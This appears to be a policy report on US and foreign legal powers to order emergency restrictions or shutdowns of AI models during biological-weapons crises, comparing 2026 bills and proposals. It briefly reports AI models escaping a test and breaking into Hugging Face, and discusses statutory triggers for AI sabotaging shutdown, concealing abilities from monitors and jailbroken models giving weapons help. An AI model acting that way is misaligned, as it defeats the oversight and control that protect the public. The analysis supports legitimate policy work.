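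Emergency authority can be set up in advance in two ways. Congress can enact a power that may be used only after an official makes a particular finding, as it did with PREP Act declarations. Agencies can also prepare to use their existing powers, which requires no new law.

### What agencies can prepare now

Prosecutors can draft a warrant application for an AI company's records, with blanks for the suspect and the evidence. The Commerce Department can draft an "is informed" letter that exempts foreign researchers who are repairing the model. Department heads can delegate their authority to deputies so someone who can sign an order is always reachable. The health department can hire biologists on standby contracts to judge an alarming transcript the same night.

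Someone also has to decide which agency does what. *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, an essay by Akash Wasil in Georgetown Security Studies Review, recommends copying the White House pandemic office, which Congress told to run drills and clarify each agency's role. Wasil complained that President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for tests to detect dangerous models but left open what the government should do when a model failed one. President Trump has since revoked the order. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, points out that there is still no federal plan for what happens after a model crosses a dangerous threshold, although California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents.

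In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026) proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, where intelligence agencies and AI companies would exchange classified information about who is trying to misuse models and how, starting with biology. Hersman formerly ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction. She notes that a company may currently break export law by passing on a dangerous test result, so it is safer for the company to keep quiet. The center would have its own secure computers and a small staff with security clearances. Participants would sign confidentiality and antitrust agreements before it opened, and they would rehearse crises together.

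Her safeguards for the companies would also limit what the center could do in an emergency. Companies would share suspicious prompts and patterns of behaviour but not logs that identify users, and the government could not use the information for punitive regulation or law enforcement. In Case C, the FBI would still have to get the suspect's name from the company. In Case A, a company might refuse to share anything if its report could lead to a takedown. Congress could reduce this problem by letting officials use shared information to issue a short safety order but not to fine or prosecute the company that supplied it.

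However well it prepares, an agency cannot command a company that has broken no law. It also cannot get a judge's approval in advance, because a warrant requires facts about a particular search, and it cannot protect a company from lawsuits by customers who lose their service. Congress can provide these things, and has done so for other emergencies.

### Two emergency powers over the electricity grid

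Section 215A of the Federal Power Act (*§ 824o–1* of the U.S. Code), which Congress added in 2015, is probably the best American model for a quick order to a private company. The president must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing, meaning that a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack is seriously harming the reliability of critical parts of the grid, or is about to. The energy secretary can then issue orders, without notice or a hearing, to the companies that own or run those parts.

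An order lasts at most 15 days. The secretary can reissue it for another 15 days only if the president confirms in writing that the emergency continues or the measure is still necessary. The president must promptly explain the original decision to Congress. A company that obeys is protected if the order makes it break other federal electricity rules, unless it acts with gross negligence. It can also recover substantial costs that it could not reasonably pass on through its prices.

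Congress gave the Energy Department 180 days to write procedures for these orders, and the department took more than two years. Under eCFR's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), an internal council meets and recommends measures, and the department consults grid operators if there is time. A company may ask the secretary to reconsider the order, or to end it because the danger has passed.

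Court review is the weak point. A company must normally ask the department for a rehearing before it can sue, and the department has 30 days to respond, so an order could expire before any judge considered it. That may be tolerable for an order to reroute electricity, but it would be a serious constitutional problem for one that restricts what millions of people can read.

Section 202(c) of the same act has a much looser trigger. It lets the Energy Department order the temporary use of power plants during a war or an "emergency". Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, describe how the department used it in May 2025 to keep open a 63-year-old coal plant in Michigan that was due to close a week later. State and federal regulators had already decided that the region did not need the plant. The owner had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices, and within months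 it had lost more than $100 million. Litigation continues over who should pay.

According to Klass and Owen, this was the first time the department had issued such an order without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator. It then issued similar orders for other old plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* found that past emergencies under section 202(c) lasted from a few hours to more than a year.

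A president could misuse section 215A by describing an ordinary computer fault as a cyberattack, but a judge could check that claim against the facts and the statutory definition. If the statute required only an "emergency," the judge would have very little to check the claim against. A law granting power over AI models should therefore specify the danger that triggers that power.

### Acting first and asking a judge afterwards

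The emergency surveillance power in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gives judges a much larger role. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, the attorney general can start surveillance up to seven days before applying to the court, but only if the facts would justify an order. He must also tell a judge at the time.

If the judge refuses to approve the surveillance, it stops, and the government cannot use the resulting information in court or in other official proceedings. The government generally cannot use information about Americans in other ways, although the attorney general can make an exception for a threat of death or serious injury. These limits give officials a good reason not to start surveillance when their case is weak.

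A takedown would need a different penalty, because a court cannot reverse a shutdown that has already happened. Congress could require the government to compensate the company for the days its model was offline if a judge found that officials had lacked the required evidence.

Congress set the surveillance deadline at 24 hours in 1978, then extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Delay matters less in a secret investigation of one foreign agent than in a public shutdown, so a takedown law should start with a shorter period.

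### Secret orders waiting for a signature

The executive branch has also drafted orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that a president can sign immediately in an emergency. The public has never seen these presidential emergency action documents. President Eisenhower's administration created the first ones in case of a nuclear attack. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that 56 were in effect in 2017.

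Presidential emergency action documents are all classified, and none has ever leaked. The Brennan Center has learned from other government records that past versions included measures to suspend the right to challenge one's detention in court, censor the news and authorise searches under a general warrant. The Fourth Amendment forbids general warrants, even those drafted in advance. There is no evidence that the relevant congressional committees have seen the documents.

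The George W. Bush Presidential Library released more than 500 pages about 2004–2008 reviews of the documents in response to Freedom of Information Act requests, but withheld another 6,000, according to the Brennan Center (2022). The secrecy has caused alarm. Abramsky (2026), in *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy*, describes warnings from two Washington insiders about what could happen if President Trump used the documents.

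An agency preparing for Case A should publish its draft order and keep only the jailbreak and the biological details secret. Lawyers outside the government could then find mistakes before a crisis, and companies could build the filters and contact lists they would need to comply with the order.

### Powers in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union already has an explicit power to have a model removed from the market. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also ask for safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. A provider that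 refuses a request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, as the European Commission's *Article 90* explains. The Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. An American law could include a similar alert, so that officials would have an opinion from someone other than the company or a rival that had found the flaw.

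The European process is poorly suited to a crisis that unfolds in hours. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before making a request. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises rules from August 2026 that let a company see the Commission's file and respond in writing before it is fined. These protections are sensible in an ordinary dispute, but Article 93 has no special procedure for an order that must take effect within hours, and no date on which a restriction automatically ends.

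Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including confiscating property without compensation, so they could cover a chatbot. But they cannot change the Human Rights Act, which protects free expression.

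The government must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Even if approved, they expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Even for COVID-19, the government relied on public-health law and a new act of Parliament instead of this power. Ministers may avoid a power that covers every kind of disaster because it is so drastic. An American version would also be much harder to defend in court.

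China has incorporated AI into its general system for managing disasters. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Guidelines issued in September 2025 apply these phases to chatbots and similar services, and sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity.

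Severity levels save time because everyone knows in advance who must act at each level. But the Chinese guidelines offer little help with limiting the government's power, and Zhang and colleagues note that China's AI rules mostly concern content and security problems rather than catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues recommend requiring developers to decide in advance which safeguards they will add when a model reaches a given dangerous capability. Many Western companies have made voluntary promises of this kind, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A government therefore cannot safely rely on such promises in place of a law.

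### The case against standby powers

Critics object that a president who has an emergency power will look for reasons to use it. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) reports that President Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, mostly to bypass Congress on subjects such as tariffs and energy. In 2019 he said of his border wall, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." President Biden also tried to use an emergency power to cancel student debt after Congress had not, but the Supreme Court stopped him.

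Emergency declarations also outlast their causes, because Congress can rarely override the president's veto. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) calls this a "one-way ratchet" and notes that the president need not make specific findings to declare an emergency. An emergency power over AI with the same defects could let a president threaten any developer whose chatbot he disliked.

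The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that fear of AI will lead officials to claim emergency powers before there is an emergency. Its proposals mainly concern governors, but most would work for federal officials too. It proposes that declaring an emergency require an objective trigger, such as a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would list the powers officials could use in AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property.

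Cato says that none of these requirements would stop a governor from responding in the first hours. The expiry date and the vote come later, so they wouldn't delay a first response, but the independent finding might, because experts could need days to agree on whether a chatbot's answer would help an attacker. Congress could solve this by letting officials issue a very short first order on their own evidence and requiring the independent finding for any extension.

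The best reply to critics of writing emergency powers in advance is that officials will act in a crisis even without them, and that improvised powers have fewer limits. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had no end date, no published standard and no hearing. Hersman calls that episode a "pickup game" in which the government and the company made up the rules as they went along. A statute with a 72-hour limit would have given Anthropic more protection.

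This reply works only if the new power replaces the improvised ones. Otherwise a president could still stretch export law whenever the statute was inconvenient. FISA tries to prevent similar evasion by declaring itself and certain criminal laws the exclusive means of domestic electronic surveillance. President George W. Bush nevertheless authorised warrantless wiretapping after the September 11 attacks. An exclusivity clause is still worth having because a president who ignores one acts against the will of Congress, and under Justice Jackson's test from *Youngstown*, presidential power is weakest in that situation.

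### What the Constitution requires

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a statute cannot let the president do whatever he thinks best about AI. Under *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), Congress must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who uses the power. Courts apply this test leniently. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only in 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it voted six to three to reject a challenge to the fund that subsidises telephone and internet service.

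Congress may also make a law take effect only when the president finds that a specified event has happened. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court accepted a trade ban that depended on the president's finding on whether Britain or France was still interfering with American ships. A takedown power that depended on a finding about biological weapons would fit this tradition. Explicitly covering AI models in the statute would also help the government with the major questions doctrine, since a company could hardly argue that Congress had not thought about them.

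An outside panel of scientists could advise on the finding, but a government official should make the decision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court objected to a law that let some coal companies set wages and hours for their competitors. A law that let AI developers vote to shut down a rival would have the same problem.

Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot keep the right to cancel an emergency order by a vote that bypasses the president. The case concerned Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya who had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. An immigration judge let him remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The law then allowed either house of Congress to overrule such decisions, and in 1975 the House of Representatives did so. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the House had legislated, because its vote changed Chadha's legal rights.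 Legislation must pass both houses and go to the president, who can veto it.

A vote by both houses to cancel a takedown would fail for the same reason unless the president had a chance to veto it. Congress can avoid the problem by making the order expire automatically unless a new law continues it. Congress could then end the restriction by letting it lapse, without the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. The statute should also forbid a new order based on the same facts, or officials could reissue the order as soon as it expired.

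### Choosing the terms

Congress would have to make at least nine choices, each of which can favour speed or protection from abuse.

| Choice | Faster | Safer from abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A broad term such as "AI emergency", which covers surprises | A named danger that a judge can check |
| Evidence | One credible report | A test that government experts have repeated |
| Decision-maker | Any authorised official on duty | A senior official who must sign personally |
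| Measures | Whatever the official thinks necessary | A fixed list, with a full shutdown last |
| Duration | Until the official lifts the order | A few days, with new evidence for each renewal |
| Notice | The order comes first and the explanation later | The company sees the evidence and can offer a repair first |
| Court review | The company must sue | The government must go to a judge by a deadline |
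| Compensation | None, so cost never delays an order | Payment if the order was unjustified |
| Reporting to Congress | A short notice afterwards | The evidence, the cost and a public summary |

Only some of the protections slow the first response. Repeating a test, finding a senior official and calling the company all take time, during which people can still use the model. An expiry date, a court deadline and a report to Congress don't delay the first response because they apply afterwards, so Congress has little reason to give them up.

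The case for compensation is harder to judge. The risk of a large bill would discourage officials from acting on a weak suspicion, but it might also make them hesitate when the danger was real. Paying only when a judge finds that the required evidence was missing would reduce that hesitation. Congress would have to set money aside because an AI company, unlike an electric utility, cannot recover its costs through regulated rates.

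### A draft power for Case A

The terms below are one possible version, with time limits chosen to fit the hours and days available in Case A.

The attorney general could issue an order after signing a finding that a hosted model is giving people practical help in making or using a biological weapon, that government testers have reproduced that help, and that the company failed to block it after a telephone call. The finding should not require the model to be uniquely dangerous, so that the attorney general could send the same order to every company whose model gives the same help.

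The first order would require the company to block a described category of biology answers within two hours, by any method it chose. It would apply to every user, so the company would not have to check anyone's nationality. People repairing or testing the model, including foreign researchers, would keep their access. The attorney general could order a full suspension only if testers could still get the dangerous answers after the company had tried a filter.

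The government would have to apply to a federal judge within 24 hours, and the order would end after 72 hours unless the judge confirmed it. This follows the *Freedman* safeguards. The company could oppose the application, and the judge could read the dangerous transcript in private. A confirmed order would last seven days. Each renewal would require a report from biologists independent of the government and the company. After 30 days, the restriction would end unless Congress passed a law to continue it. The restriction would end sooner if the testers could no longer make the model give dangerous answers.

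Suppose the jailbreak appears at 6 p.m. on a Friday. Testers reproduce the answer by 9, and the company says it needs the weekend to investigate. The attorney general signs the order at 10, and by midnight the model is refusing almost all advanced biology questions. The government must apply to the judge by 10 p.m. on Saturday. If the judge has not confirmed the order by 10 p.m. on Monday, the company may remove the filter.

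Within 48 hours, the attorney general would send Congress the finding and a cost estimate. Customers could not sue the company for obeying, unless it had been grossly negligent. The statute would also forbid officials from using any other law to cut off the general public's access to a hosted model because of biological danger. They could still use sanctions, warrants and criminal charges against a known attacker.

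## Would the proposals of 2026 close the gaps?

None of the main proposals of 2026 would fully close the gap in Case A, where a jailbroken model gives weapons help to anyone who asks and no official clearly has the power to stop it from giving that help to Americans. California's plan comes closest, but it is only a recommendation. The leading federal bill is mainly about AI systems that escape their developers' control, and it may not apply when a model does what an attacker asks. Several other proposals would require safety tests before a model's release. Those tests could prevent some crises, but the proposals would not give officials the power to issue an order once a crisis had begun.

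### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system.

The power in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a draft that Lieu posted, would cover only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It would apply only if the company offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A small biology model such as Evo would almost certainly fall below both thresholds.

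The revenue test exempts smaller firms, but it may also exclude the newest models, which are the most likely to surprise officials. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill could not have covered Fable 5 before 2027. CISA could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year. In doing so, it would have to consider biological capabilities, the burden on small businesses and how developers release model weights.

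### Would helping an attacker count?

DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
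- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

In Case A, the weapons answers are unintended because the company trained its model to refuse them. But the second trigger applies only after deaths or major damage, when shutting off the model would do little to stop the outbreak. The model is also not hiding anything or resisting a shutdown.

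The government's best argument would be loss of control. The bill's examples of this include a system "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer in a "high-stakes context". DHS could say that a jailbroken model does this when it explains how to grow a dangerous virus. The company would reply that a chatbot answering a question is a tool in a person's hands and is not pursuing a goal of its own. The bill's other examples support the company, since they include a system that subverts its monitors or gets hold of its own weights. In the eviction case, the Supreme Court used a statute's examples to narrow a broad phrase, and a court could easily do the same here.

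An attacker who had built his own software on top of the model might count as its "operator", in which case an operator would have intended the goal after all.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also set rules on which incidents count. But the bill's posted text lets CISA change the definitions of companies and systems, not incidents, so the agency probably could not add biological misuse. Congress could add it through one more trigger, for systems that give people serious help with a biological weapon. This may have support in both parties. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who favours a kill switch, named bioterrorism as one of the risks lawmakers should address, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

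The bill could help in Case A even without a covered incident. A company would have to maintain the ability to suspend any account or "use pattern" that it or DHS identified as risking a violation of law. If DHS described the jailbreak, the company could block it quickly. But the bill does not clearly require the company to use this ability when DHS asks, unless there is an emergency order.

The bill would do almost nothing in Case B. Lieu says in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because people can change a model however they want once they have downloaded it. His claim may be slightly too broad, since a cloud company that earned enough from hosting a large open-weight model might meet the bill's definition. Even then, an order would stop only that company's service.

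In Case C, the suspect runs his own copy of a model for his own use, so the bill would not cover him, and it probably would not cover the company that rents him the server. Officials do not need the bill in this case because a warrant already lets them search and disable the server.

### How a DHS order would work

The bill offers more choices than the June 2026 export order against Anthropic did. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) calls that order an improvised use of a blunt trade instrument, with no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. The bill would require CISA to consider a graduated system in which a company might slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities or move customers to an earlier version before shutting the model off. In Case A, the obvious first step would be to disable advanced biology answers.

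Lieu says the government would start with restrictions and order a shutdown only when nothing less would work. Under the text, an order must be "proportionate" to the incident, but CISA need only consider the graduated system, and DHS does not have to try a filter before a shutdown.

A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and notify users where it could. Anadolu Agency says the company would operate the switch itself and DHS would get no direct access to its servers. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that had only just met the $500 million threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

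The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days. The text does not require the company to wait for DHS first, so it could file on the first day.

These protections fall short of the *Freedman* safeguards for an order that restricts speech, because DHS would never have to go to a judge and the order would have no end date. DHS might avoid this problem when a system was attacking computers, because it would be regulating what a machine did. DHS would have much more trouble if it stretched "loss of control" to cover answers about biology.

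Critics of the bill have focused on misuse and unintended effects. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says officials are "far more likely" to use the power wrongly than to stop an emergency. He also expects companies to do the minimum that the rules require instead of competing on safety, and foreign developers to benefit because American law does not bind them. The article compares the bill to a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch, which failed partly because of fears for free speech.

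Lieu replies that the government already recalls dangerous cars, food and toys, and that his bill would not change how companies build their models. His reply addresses the concern about cost well. Anthropic switched off two models within hours in June, so a company with a hosted model should not have to spend much to show that it can do the same. Thierer's worry about false assurance is harder to dismiss, because a company could pass every shutdown test and still be unable to block a particular jailbreak. The recall comparison does not answer the concern about misuse either, but an expiry date and a deadline for going to court would.

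In late November, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

### California's emergency shutdown

On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that a state agency had prepared with four outside experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown.

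The shutdown power's trigger suits biological threats better than the federal bill's does. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The first condition does not require the AI to act on its own, so it could cover a person who uses a model to make a weapon.

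An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and to lift the order once the danger had passed. In Case A, this would encourage them to try a biology filter before a full shutdown. A filter would also be easier to defend under the First Amendment.

The company could still dispute whether the threat was imminent, since an attack might be months away. Officials could answer that the model was releasing the instructions now and nobody could take them back. The legislature could avoid the argument by defining the threat to include serious help with weapons that a model is already providing.

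CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system. A company that promised to investigate over the weekend might say it had not refused. A short legal deadline for containing the system would settle whether it had. The recommendations would also cut the time for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which is still slow for Case A but faster than the 15 days the federal bill would allow.

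California could easily enforce an order against a company based in the state. The company's objection that one state was deciding for the whole country would be weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all the affected farms were in other states. But the pork law covered sales inside California, so an order that applied only within the state would be easier to defend. Such an order would leave the model available to an attacker in Nevada.

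Congress could also override parts of the plan. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on advanced AI, would, as introduced, stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would block much of California's testing system, though perhaps not its shutdown power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, is rewriting the bill to displace only weaker state laws.

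The recommendations would require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, which nobody can do after publishing the weights. Unless the legislature made an exception, this requirement could amount to a ban on releasing large open-weight models, which the drafters may not have intended. A ban would prevent some versions of Case B, but it would seriously hinder researchers and would not retrieve copies already in circulation.

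California has none of these powers yet. Legislators could propose bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would probably be the one to sign or veto them.

### Testing models before release

Other proposals are meant to keep dangerous models from reaching the public. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY), would make developers give the NSA access to certain models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that reviewers would check whether a model could assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

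If the final regulations cover open-weight models, the review would be most useful in Case B, because it would happen before anyone could download the weights. It would help less in Case A, because it may miss a flaw like the Fable 5 jailbreak, which Amazon's researchers found within days of the model's release.

The bill might even delay a safety fix. Developers would need a new review after "substantial modifications", so a company that had retrained its model to block a jailbreak might have to wait weeks before putting it back online. An exception for emergency fixes would solve this. The bill was before two House committees in November. Gottheimer has also introduced the CHINA FIREWALL Act, which would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices but would not affect private copies.

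The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on December 4, is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and ban the most dangerous ones outright. The institute's reasons include the risk that AI could help with biological weapons. The bill's summary describes no emergency order, so its value in Case A would depend on whether the ban could apply to a model that had already passed its tests.

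Mandatory testing could raise the same First Amendment problems as a licensing system. The NSA bill's deadline would lessen those problems, because a slow agency could not keep a model off the market indefinitely.

*Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), proposes testing rules designed for biology. The rules would apply to AI models and automated laboratories above set levels of computing power and biological capability. Developers would test models before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, could set the standards.

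The monitoring and reporting would help in the first hours of Case A, because officials could learn about the jailbreak from the company instead of from a rival or a newspaper. But the report's main recommendations on prevention do not include a takedown order. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept that regulation can be costly, and suggest giving developers that use strong safeguards tax credits, preference in government purchasing and protection from some lawsuits.

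Their recommendations would help more in Case C. DNA suppliers would have to screen every customer and order, and check what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Buyers of benchtop DNA machines would also have to pass checks, and the machines would block dangerous sequences. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would extend biosafety rules to all laboratories, including cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers. Without that rule, a suspect could avoid a DNA supplier's checks by having a cloud lab do the work.

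### A written finding before a shutdown

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes limits on future emergency orders rather than a new power. The government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before ordering a company to suspend public access to a model. The commerce and intelligence committees of both houses would receive the finding within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

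The notice would not slow the first response, because Congress could receive the finding after the order took effect. The word "harm" is a bigger problem. In Case A, a model may give out weapons instructions for days before anyone falls ill, and a company could argue that no harm had occurred yet. The law would also need to cover imminent danger.

Under the proposal, CAISI would assess models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict one only after a written CAISI finding. People who test models would therefore judge the evidence. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director, so it might struggle to produce a finding on short notice. The bureau would also still have trouble restricting an American user's access unless Congress gave it authority over domestic use.

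The Atlantic Council wants the government to publish its criteria, including how much notice a company gets and how the company can appeal. It had hoped the Commerce Department would do this in the voluntary testing framework due on August 1, but says lasting protection needs a statute. In December, the proposal was still a recommendation.

### The biosecurity bills

Congress also has several narrower bills on biology. As Legis1 (2026) describes them, none creates a power to act in an emergency:

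- **H.R. 3029** would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for synthetic DNA.
- **S. 3741** would address the government's biosecurity authorities more broadly.
- **S. 4363**, the Engineering Biology Readiness Act, would add engineered organisms to the government's next biodefense threat assessment.
- **S. 4069** would set standards for biological data used in AI.

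H.R. 3029 could help suppliers recognise a dangerous order in Case C, but a standard alone does not require companies to follow it or allow officials to hold a parcel. S. 4363 would produce a study that, according to Legis1, would include recommendations for modernising the law. A later Congress could use them to write a screening requirement or an emergency power. S. 3741 has the most room for enforceable duties because its subject is broader.

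Life scientists, AI companies and biotechnology developers asked Congress in June to make DNA screening mandatory. The four bills were still pending in July, and none appears to have become law by early December.

### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

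The accord is voluntary and gives no agency the power to order a takedown. An auditor might notice a weak biology filter before an attacker does, which would help in Case A. The promises could also have an indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers. A company that advertised controls it did not have might face a claim, but the claim would take months and would address the false promise rather than the dangerous model.

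The table compares the proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Case A: hosted model | Case B: published weights | Case C: suspect and DNA order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order possible only if misuse counts as loss of control | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | House committee |
| California recommendations | Order probably possible | Could discourage release; cannot recall copies | Almost nothing | Need a state law |
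| American AI Security Act | Review before release | Could stop an American release | Nothing | House committees |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Testing before release | Could stop a release, if it covers open weights | Nothing | Model bill |
| Belfer Center recommendations | Testing, monitoring and reporting | Testing before release | Mandatory DNA screening | Need new laws |
| Atlantic Council proposal | Limits on a shutdown order | Nothing | Nothing | Needs a new law for lasting effect |
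| Biosecurity bills | Nothing | Better DNA standards | Better DNA standards | Apparently still pending |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls | Voluntary controls before release | Nothing | Signed; not enforceable |

### What the next Congress might pass

Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by January 3 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster.

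President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and his June order on AI testing expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. To override a veto, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks kill switches and incident reporting may have majorities that large, though he is less sure of this than of support for export controls. Lieu cites polling in which 86% of voters wanted AI companies to be able to shut down or slow their systems.

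Such broad support probably depends on keeping the bill simple. A biological trigger would add little complexity, but a court deadline and compensation could lead to long negotiations. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would give Congress another chance to add those two provisions.
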